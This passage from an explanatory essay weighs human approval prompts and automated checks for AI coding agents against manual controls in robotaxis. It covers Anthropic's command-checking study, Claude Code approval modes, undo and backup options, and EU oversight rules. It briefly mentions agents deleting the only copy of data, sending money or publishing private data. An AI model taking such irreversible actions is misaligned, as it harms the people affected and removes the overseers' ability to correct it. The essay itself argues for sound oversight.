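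The human-error argument is weaker for agents than for vehicles because an unnecessary intervention usually does less harm. A passenger who brakes for no reason may cause a crash, but a user who rejects a harmless action usually just makes the agent try again. Approval prompts do harm mainly when they are so frequent that people stop reading them or switch them off. That problem is a good reason to reduce the number of prompts, but hardly justifies removing them all.

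The evidence for replacing human control with automation is more direct for AI agents than for cars. Anthropic tested people and its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Waymo's crash record cannot be used to compare cars with and without manual controls, because every car in it had a steering wheel and pedals.

Restoring the control is also far easier in software. Claude Code users can change the approval mode with a keyboard shortcut, while a Cybercab owner who wants a brake pedal needs a different car. But a software control is also easy to lose, as Cursor's ticked box shows. The people affected can't always choose the setting, either. An employer can fix it for all its staff, and PocketOS's customers had no say in how the company used its agent.

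Many of an agent's mistakes can be undone if someone has kept a copy, unlike an injury to a pedestrian. A company can therefore reasonably let an agent edit files without asking, on evidence that would be much too weak for a car in traffic. This argument is less convincing when the agent can send money, publish private data or delete the only copy of something, because those actions may be impossible to undo.

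The law treats robotaxis and AI agents very differently. Zoox waited four years after certifying its robotaxi for permission to run it commercially. Anthropic made its check the default in Claude Code about five months after introducing it, and needed no certificate or exemption. Anthropic also chose which tests to run and which results to publish. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of agents, but only in high-risk uses.

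Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later study supports that view. Anthropic also wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene when it matters. That requires a stop button that works and, for undoing the agent's actions, a backup it can't delete. Neither creates the friction Anthropic objects to, because neither interrupts anyone until it's needed.
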